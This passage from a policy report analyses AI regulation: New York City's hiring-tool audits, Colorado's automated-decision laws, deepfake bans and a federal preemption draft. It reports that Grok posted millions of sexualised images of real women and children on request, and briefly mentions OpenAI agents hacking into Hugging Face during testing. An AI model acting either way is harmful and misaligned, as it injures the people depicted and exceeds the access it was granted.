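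The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence means little, since the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint forms, staff training, yearly monitoring of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Those refusals leave the largest gap in enforcement open, because applicants are least likely to report the employers that are least likely to comply.

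The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations, and advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144 since the Comptroller's audit.

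### Colorado's 2024 Act

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, in fields including jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education and health care.

The central duty in Colorado's Act was for developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which included results that unlawfully disadvantaged a protected group even if nobody had intended it. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and after substantial changes, and explain decisions that went against people. A company that took the listed steps gained a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt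 from the heaviest paperwork. Developers and deployers had to report discrimination to the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act.

Businesses lobbied against the Act from the start, and Polis had signed it with reservations. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. StateScoop (2026) reports that the delay was meant to allow time for revisions and that a working group Polis set up proposed a substantially different framework in March. With weeks left in the legislative session, nobody had introduced a bill based on it.

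### The xAI lawsuit

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act, claiming that it violated several parts of the Constitution. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. It argued that the Act violated the guarantee of equal protection because it required AI companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination intended to promote diversity.

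Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarises the argument that a system's results will inevitably differ between groups, so deployers who fear liability will adjust it until the differences disappear, and adjusting for race or sex will become the normal way to comply. If a lender's model doesn't use race but approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the lender could set a lower bar for Black applicants, which would itself be discrimination. It could also look for a model that predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap, or drop a factor that adds little accuracy and penalises people from certain neighbourhoods.

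The Act required reasonable care, which the lender could show by taking the second course, so it did not force anyone to use quotas. But a cautious company might well have treated equal numbers as the safest defence. If a court accepted the government's argument in full, the effects would also extend far beyond AI, because federal employment law has restricted unintentional discrimination since a 1971 Supreme Court decision.

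No court has ruled on the argument. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that his order protects companies from penalties and investigation for any violation until 14 days after the court decides whether to block the law. xAI had 28 days to file a new motion or complaint once Colorado adopted rules or replaced the Act (HR Dive, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the original law that summer, and that a federal executive order against state AI laws had complicated matters further.

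The legislature then acted within about two weeks. Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 Act will therefore never take effect.

### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the term "high-risk AI" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" in much the same fields. It applies from 1 January 2027.

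| Duty | 2024 Act (never in force) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Developers and deployers use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Notice | Before the decision, with the system's purpose | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
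| Explanation | Main reasons for an adverse decision and how the system contributed | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role, with more detail on request |
| Human review | An appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Review by a trained person with power to change the result, where commercially reasonable |
| Developer documentation | Uses, limits, training data and bias testing, plus reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Uses, limits, categories of training data, instructions and notice of important updates |

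Rejected job applicants could learn less about why they were turned down under the new law than under the 2024 Act. Under the Act, an employer would have had to give an applicant the main reasons, such as a gap in her employment history. Under the new law, it could tell her that software ranked all the applicants and that a recruiter read only the top 50 applications, without explaining why she ranked 200th. She can ask which kinds of personal data the software used and correct factual errors. If it recorded two years of experience instead of 12, she can have that fixed and ask for a new decision. She cannot use this right to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

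Colorado's definition of the software it covers is much broader than New York City's. In Colorado, software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer that gives its software 30% of the weight in a hiring decision is not covered by Local Law 144, but would almost certainly have duties in Colorado. Colorado's legislature excluded spell-checkers, simple spreadsheets, and tools that only summarise information for a person to review.

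General chatbots are also outside the definition if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. But if a manager pastes 40 CVs into ChatGPT and asks for the best five, the manager intends to use it for a hiring decision, so the exclusion probably fails and the employer becomes a deployer. OpenAI would owe the employer no documentation, because a developer has duties only if it has offered its product for this kind of use. The employer has to pass on only the technical details that the developer supplies, so the applicant would learn little about why the chatbot preferred others.

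Under this arrangement, developers' duties depend on the intended use of their product, not on its capabilities or, as in entity-based regulation, the size of the company. When a court finds illegal discrimination, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, so a large software company cannot make a small employer pay for a biased product.

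### Enforcement and the unfinished rules

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job. From January 2028 he must report every year how many cases he has brought and how many companies failed to correct their violations, a kind of record that New York City lacks.

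Breaches should be somewhat easier to find than in New York, because everyone who gets an adverse decision is supposed to receive a description of the software's part in it. But a company that sends nothing leaves its applicants as uninformed as before. The human reviewer must consider the main evidence and not simply default to the software's answer, which is also hard to enforce. If a reviewer upholds 99% of the software's decisions, the reviewer may be rubber-stamping them or the software may be very good, and the attorney general would have to examine individual files to find out which.

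The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start. His department published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The department says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this promise is not binding and that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they must follow them. It asks for 12 more months, or for staged dates that begin with the most important duties, such as human review.

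The Chamber also wants the department to narrow a draft rule on when to presume that software has materially influenced a decision. The presumption matters because New York's experience suggests that employers will often decide that the law doesn't cover them if the definition leaves them room to. Under a presumption, they would have to prove that the software did not materially influence the decision. Other groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), have urged the department to strengthen the rules.

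The xAI suit has not stopped the new law so far. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the suit could still delay the law, and the case was open in June. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still advised privacy professionals to prepare for 1 January, when California's own regulations on automated decisions also take effect.

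A new challenge would probably be harder to win because the law no longer includes the duty to prevent unintentional disparities, which the Justice Department attacked. Most of what remains requires companies to state facts about their own decisions, and the judge who upheld New York's notice about algorithmic prices applied a lenient test to that kind of disclosure.

### What compliance would cost

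The strongest complaint about laws like Colorado's first Act is that they make ordinary companies write reports about ordinary software. The argument was fiercest over House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered in 2025. According to K&L Gates' *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers* (2025), the bill would have required companies deploying high-risk AI to assess each system's impact twice a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, check it annually for discrimination, and suspend it if it might not comply.

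Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argued in a blog post that developers modify leading language models almost every month. Fortune (2025) quotes his prediction that companies would be "writing and updating these compliance documents constantly". He was right that companies would have to update the documents repeatedly, but a single assessment could cover all the changes of the previous 90 days, so a company would need perhaps three or four a year rather than twelve.

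The bill's scope was a bigger problem than the frequency. Suppose a hotel chain advertises for receptionists on a social network, whose software decides which users see the advertisement. People who never see it cannot apply. If that selection counted as a substantial factor in access to a job, placing the advertisement might have made the hotel chain a deployer, which would have owed an impact assessment of software it could not inspect. The bill would separately have required social networks to stop advertisers from using AI in ways that could expose users to algorithmic discrimination.

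Supporters of these laws reply that the cost should fall on those who choose to automate decisions. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants they see, while a flawed tool repeats the same mistake for everyone who applies, often at many companies. Supporters can also argue that ordinary discrimination law works badly without such duties because it relies on victims to suspect discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is suing the hiring software company Workday over alleged discrimination, had applied for more than 100 jobs through its systems, which gave him more reason to suspect the software than most rejected applicants would have.

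Developers could do much of the paperwork once for all their customers, which would address the complaint about repeated assessments better than the complaint about scope. A hotel chain gains nothing from filing a copy of the social network's report, and a duty on the network itself would serve applicants better.

There is little evidence of the real cost, because Texas never passed the broad version and Colorado never enforced it. The Chamber complains that Colorado has published no cost estimate even for its narrower rules. New York City's audit requirement is in force, but so few employers follow it that it provides little evidence of what full compliance would cost or how many employers would give up useful software.

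Texas chose a less demanding approach. In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed a narrower version of the state's AI bill, described in K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). The law doesn't require employers to do impact assessments and concentrates on specific harmful uses, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. A difference in results between groups cannot by itself prove an intent to discriminate. Companies have much less paperwork, but the law gives almost no help to an applicant harmed by carelessly built software, because it requires proof of intent.

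### The postponed European duties

The European Union's AI Act follows the approach that Colorado abandoned. Its list of high-risk systems explicitly includes those intended to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Colorado's new law, by contrast, excludes advertising from the decisions it covers.

Article 26 will require European deployers to oversee and monitor high-risk systems and keep records, and will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is close to what Colorado's first Act offered. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies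 that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to write one, so the European rules are lighter on this point than House Bill 1709 would have been. The provider does most of the testing and documentation before selling the system.

The AI Act also deals better with companies that decide the rules do not apply to them. A provider may conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. New York City could similarly require employers that use screening software to keep a short written record of why they think Local Law 144 does not apply. Levine's staff could then ask for the record and question any employer that had none.

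None of the high-risk duties is in force yet. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses to 2 December 2027. Legislators wanted to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards companies are supposed to follow. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in Europe has to rely on older laws, mainly those on discrimination and data protection. The EU's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions that software makes without human involvement, but an employer can often avoid that rule by having a recruiter make the final choice.

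## Sexual deepfakes: from punishing the sharer to banning the tool

The Digital Omnibus, which postponed Europe's rules on hiring software, also amended the AI Act to ban companies from selling AI systems in the EU for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a few months after Britain and Minnesota banned such tools. Before these bans, most laws on sexual deepfakes punished the person who shared an image.

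Sexual deepfakes harm many people, and few defend them. Umbach et al. (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes and 1.8% admitted making or sharing them. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and one in 17 said they had been targets. Both surveys probably undercount victims, because many never learn that an image exists. Women and girls make up 99% of victims, according to Euronews (2026).

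Euronews also reports that AI-made images of child sexual abuse have increased by more than 26,000% since 2024. That seems to match counts by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such material removed, which found 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and more than 3,400 in 2025. The percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small.

### The American crime of publishing

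The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent a crime, whether the images are real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person was identifiable, had not agreed to publication and had not willingly exposed the same thing in public. They must also show that the image was not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either meant to cause harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime, but making an image is not, so a man who uses an app to undress a colleague in a photograph and keeps the result on his phone has not broken the Act.

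The first conviction came in April 2026, almost 11 months after the Act became law. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, had harassed several women with calls, texts and postings. The U.S. Department of Justice found more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 AI models on his phone. He used them to make over 700 images for a website devoted to child sexual abuse, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse, both older offences, so prosecutors could have brought much of the case without the new law.

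Federal authorities have also used the Act against large-scale publishers. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that they had seized the domain names of sites that carried fake nudes of famous women, including CFAKE.com. A seizure removes a whole collection at once, but the owner can reopen under another name.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The Act's second part applies to platforms and took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform that receives a valid request from the person shown must remove the image and its duplicates within 48 hours or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and, according to Newsroom America, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the first days. It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act yet.

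A victim has to find the image before she can request its removal, and by then other people have seen it. According to Inside Privacy, services must also remove identical copies, but a second fake made from the same photograph needs a second request. The removal duty applies only to services where users can post, so it does not cover an app that makes a fake nude and gives it to one customer.

The Act can also suppress lawful speech. It protects platforms that remove material in good faith, and 48 hours is little time to investigate a complaint, so platforms are safest deleting whatever people complain about. Someone who dislikes a lawful photograph could exploit this to get it removed.

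### Britain criminalises making and asking

British lawmakers also criminalised steps that come before sharing. Sharing a sexual deepfake had been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024, and Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one of an adult or to request one. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person "in an intimate state". The maximum sentence is six months in prison, and having a reasonable excuse is a defence.

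Requesting an image is an offence even if nobody makes it, and regardless of where the person receiving the request is. That covers someone who pays a stranger abroad to fake a nude of his former girlfriend. Someone who gets the picture by prompting a chatbot has probably committed the other offence, creating an image.

Parliament passed these provisions in mid-2025, but they came into force only in February 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that critics had accused the government of delay, and that it acted only when prompted by a scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

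### The Grok episode

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on Musk's social network X, and anyone there can ask it in a public reply to alter a picture. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. Using AI to help classify them, it judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualised, which implies about three million in all, or 190 a minute according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In a separate analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. That count covered nine days,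 according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less reliable because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than "illegal", since it includes people in revealing clothes, and some of the images may not have shown real people. Even if only one in a hundred of the three million images broke a criminal law, that would be 30,000 offences in 11 days.

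X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Charging for the tool reduces casual use and attaches a payment record to each request. X added further restrictions on 14 January, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app would still undress real people. The solicitor Helen Holder notes that the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. The EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy* describes a joint statement of concern by 61 data protection authorities.

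Publishing sexual deepfakes had been a federal crime in the United States for seven months when this began, and sharing them had been a crime in Britain for nearly two years, but neither law prevented it.

### Why punishing individuals fell short

The Grok case raised a legal question about who had published the images. Users typed the requests, but xAI's own account posted the images. The Take It Down Act punishes anyone who knowingly publishes such images, and no court appears to have decided whether asking a chatbot to post one counts as publishing it.

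A more basic difficulty in most cases is that the victim does not know who made the image. According to Court Watch, Strahler posted pictures of one woman and her mother to an anonymous adult website, which the Dutch authorities took offline in May 2026, after he had pleaded guilty. Police found him, but he had contacted his victims repeatedly. Someone who posts once from a throwaway account leaves far less evidence to trace. The tool's operator can often identify the user when the victim can't, and xAI has begun suing people whom it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images.

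Many offenders are also children. In December 2024 prosecutors in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, charged two teenage boys over 347 fake images and videos of 60 girls, most of them schoolmates. The school had received an anonymous tip in November 2023, but police learned of the images only in mid-2024. Prison is a poor punishment for a 14-year-old, and the pictures have already spread through the school by the time a youth court hears the case.

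Convicting the person who shared a deepfake does not make people forget what they saw. Viewers are still influenced by a video they know is fake, as Clark and Lewandowsky found with faked confessions. Euronews cites research linking threats to publish sexual images with higher odds of suicide plans and self-harm. In the Lacey case, Judge Wilner could strike the false brief before it affected the result, but a court has no comparable remedy for a girl whose classmates have already seen a fake nude.

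### Going after the tools

The first suits against nudification sites, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, relied on older law. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 sites under California's unfair competition statute. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 ten of them had shut down or blocked Californians. In June 2025 Meta sued the maker of a nudification app in Hong Kong, because it kept buying ads on Facebook and Instagram after Meta had removed earlier ones. Such suits can close a site, but some of the San Francisco defendants were in Estonia, and a new site costs little to open.

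In 2026 lawmakers therefore wrote rules for the tools themselves.

| Law | What it forbids | Who is bound | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, crime | Publishing or threatening to publish | Individuals | In force since May 2025 | 2 years in prison, or 3 if a minor is shown |
| Take It Down Act, removal | Leaving an image up 48 hours after a valid request | Platforms | In force since May 2026 | $53,088 per violation |
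| Britain, 2025 Act | Creating or requesting | Individuals | In force since February 2026 | 6 months in prison |
| Britain, 2026 Act | Making or supplying a tool for the purpose | Developers and suppliers | In force since 29 June 2026 | 3 years in prison |
| Minnesota | Letting users make such images | Website operators, software developers | In force from 1 August 2026, on hold since 2 October | $500,000 civil penalty |
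| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Supplying such a system, or using one for the purpose | Providers and deployers | Applies since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for generating fake intimate images. The offence applies if a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would consider the thing to be for that use. This covers an app that advertises "undress anyone" but almost certainly not a photo editor. Developers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual images. Managers who consented to the offence are liable as well as the company. The Act also introduced a 48-hour removal duty for platforms, with personal criminal liability for some who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke (2026).

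The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). National governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes these additions to the scandal and a group of 57 members of the Parliament. The EU's Official Journal published the final text on 24 July.

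The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The only way out is consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A companion clause, (bb), covers child sexual abuse material. Paragraph 1a then narrows the ban. A provider breaks it in two situations:

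- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for this purpose. The AI Act does not count private, non-professional users as deployers, so a schoolboy who fakes a nude of a classmate does not break the ban, but he is still subject to national criminal law.

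The second situation describes Grok better than it describes a nudification app, but many of Grok's pictures would still have been lawful under it. The EU law's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, including most of the bikini images that caused the outcry.

### Minnesota's ban in court

Minnesota's legislators passed the first American ban on sexual deepfake tools by 197 votes to 1. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not shown in the original photograph. Victims can sue for damages.

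xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes its argument as one of free speech, that the law restricts images by content and covers too much. In particular, xAI objects that the definition of "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public, according to Fortune (2026). Its complaint pointed out that kindergarten teachers use its image tool for dinosaur colouring pages. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that the ban does not apply to dinosaurs.

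On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's nudification ban. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, which suggested that it did not fear serious harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The same court had denied emergency relief against Minnesota's election deepfake law because the challenger had waited too long. The Eighth Circuit has not decided whether the nudification ban is constitutional.

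If judges apply strict scrutiny, xAI can point to the federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes and to its own suits against users as less restrictive measures. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) also quotes xAI's claim that the image tool has "rigorous protections". The state's best answer is that the events of January happened when publishing such images was already a federal crime.

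The ban had an effect before the court paused it. xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota by the time Frank ruled, according to Ticong (2026), *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. A company with assets and a reputation responds to a $500,000 penalty much faster than an anonymous foreign site does, so a tool ban may work best on large general-purpose products that were never built for abuse.

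### Other models and lawful images

One objection to all these bans is that other software can do the same job. Strahler had more than 100 models on one phone, so closing any single service would not have stopped him. Users of open-weight image models can also remove the safeguards, and British and EU law treat these models differently. The British ban applies to a "thing", which includes information in electronic form, so it can cover a file of model weights if a reasonable person would see the file as meant for faking nudes. The EU ban may not cover a bare model, just as the Act's labelling duties do not. For open-source releases, the recitals call only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributes the system. It is unclear when removing a filter becomes a "significant technical modification".

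Bans can make abuse rarer by removing the easy route, even though a determined offender will find another. People could make fake nudes with open-weight models for years before Grok, but doing it well took some patience and skill, whereas on X it took one public reply.

The other objection is that banning the tool could also block lawful images. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026), a critic of internet regulation, condemns nudification apps but calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad". If the law's definition is as broad as xAI alleges, it might come close to covering a swimwear shop's software that shows a customer how a bikini would look on her. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the EU ban but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. The final text largely addresses that concern. Its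 recitals protect try-on apps, medical simulations, mammograms and non-realistic art, and allow testers to check whether a system can produce child abuse material.

Consent is the hardest part to check, because one picture may be made with the person's agreement and an identical one without it. The EU therefore expects companies that offer tools for lawful intimate images to collect proof of consent. Tech Policy Press quotes the researcher Silvia Semenzin, who wants whoever makes or shares the image to bear the burden of proving consent. She also mentions AI pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some may experience as a serious violation. A ban based on nudity would not cover these pictures, since they are not sexually explicit.

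### Why other tools are harder to ban

Nudification apps are unusually easy to outlaw because they have almost no lawful use. General image generators have many lawful uses, but their developers can recognise much of the forbidden output from the image itself and block it without losing many customers.

Most of the tools in this field offer neither advantage. The same chatbot can invent a case for one lawyer and find a useful one for another, and banning it would punish both. A fake video of a candidate may be satire or fraud depending on where somebody posts it and with what caption, which the software's developer cannot see. Hiring software gives the same kind of score whether or not the employer uses it fairly. For tools like these, lawmakers could copy only the second half of the EU's provision, the duty to have reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. That duty would not work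 as a ban, and its effect would depend on what counted as reasonable.

Voice cloning falls somewhere in between. People who are losing their speech and audiobook publishers use it, but a provider can ask the speaker to read aloud a sentence giving permission before it copies the voice. Steve Kramer's contractor could not have met that condition when he cloned President Biden's voice.

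## A federal proposal to let states regulate use but not development

American states wrote most of the use-side laws described so far, and Congress could override them by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is known as preemption. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but would let them regulate what people do with a model after its release. The text is a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before they introduce a bill.

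In return, the draft would require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish safety information about each new model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

### The moratorium and the executive order

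Congress had rejected a broader plan a year earlier. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House wanted a direct ban, while the Senate version tied it to federal funding, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). The moratorium would have blocked rules on use as well as development, probably including Colorado's law on automated decisions and the companion-chatbot laws. Negotiators shortened it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

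President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). It directed the White House science office to recommend legislation overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It also directed the attorney general to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or pressure legislatures. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

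Pressure from the administration has already pushed some states away from regulating developers, before any federal statute requires it. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that frontier-model bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed after federal pressure, and that a Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funding. The order exempts child-safety measures, so states have concentrated on companion chatbots.

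### What section 121 covers

Section 121 of the draft would bar states and local governments from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines a model as the numerical weights that a machine-learning process calculates from training data. Development means what a developer does before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, testing it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment means making the model available for others to use, copy or combine with other software.

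Section 121 has three exceptions. States keep their laws of general applicability and their common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence. They also keep laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, including offering or using any product built on a model, and the powers that the draft gives them. Section 121 and the federal audits both lapse after three years unless Congress renews them.

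Most of the rules on use in earlier sections are easy to classify under this text. Florida's rule on citations applies to every filing, so it is a law of general applicability. New York's notice about algorithmic prices, New York City's audits of hiring software and California's ban on passing off service bots as human all concern products already in use.

The draft separates development from use at the moment of release, so it counts some conduct that looks more like use as development. For example, OpenAI was testing models when its agents hacked into Hugging Face, and that testing counts as development if OpenAI had not yet released them. A state could still prosecute the hacking under its ordinary criminal law, but it could not write a special rule for such tests.

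A hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as the developer of the new version, so a state could regulate how the hospital's doctors use the model but could not specifically regulate the fine-tuning.

### Laws the sponsors expect to override

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States would lose their own statutes, but their attorneys general could enforce the federal duties.

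The proposal would also override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. The proposal's sponsors object that the law has no size threshold and so burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies.

The sponsors also expect to override the watermarking duty in California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942. But that duty applies only to systems that companies have already released, and software can add a watermark to a finished picture without changing the model. A judge reading section 121 alone might well treat watermarking as a post-deployment activity. The sponsors, who would replace the duty with voluntary federal standards, seem to read "development" more broadly than their text supports.

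If California could no longer require developers to include provenance data in AI output, it would still require large platforms to look for that data in uploads. That rule depends on developers including the data. The loss might be small in practice, because the EU's AI Act requires the same companies to mark their output in Europe.

### Bullock and the missing word

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks section 121 would reach much further. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judges it harmful on balance because of what it would stop states from doing.

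His argument depends on how courts read the words "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law with a connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal spam law, which covers only laws that name the subject. Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, as they have with federal laws on energy, air pollution and meat.

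In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced another way. Bullock concludes that section 121 would probably override any state law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

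On that reading, he thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's SB 26-189 and a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is unsure about chatbot laws such as Idaho's, which apply to operators but might require changes to a model's training.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a blog post from Out of Control, replies that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". Few companies train the leading models, but very many build products on them, and state laws usually call both groups developers. Under section 121, building a product on an existing model without altering its weights is not development. The post concludes that most of Colorado's law would survive, as would the Texas law, which in any case bars penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Operators can comply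 with Idaho's statute through filters, age settings, instructions to the model and crisis procedures, and under that statute a model's developer is not liable for violations by a third-party operator.

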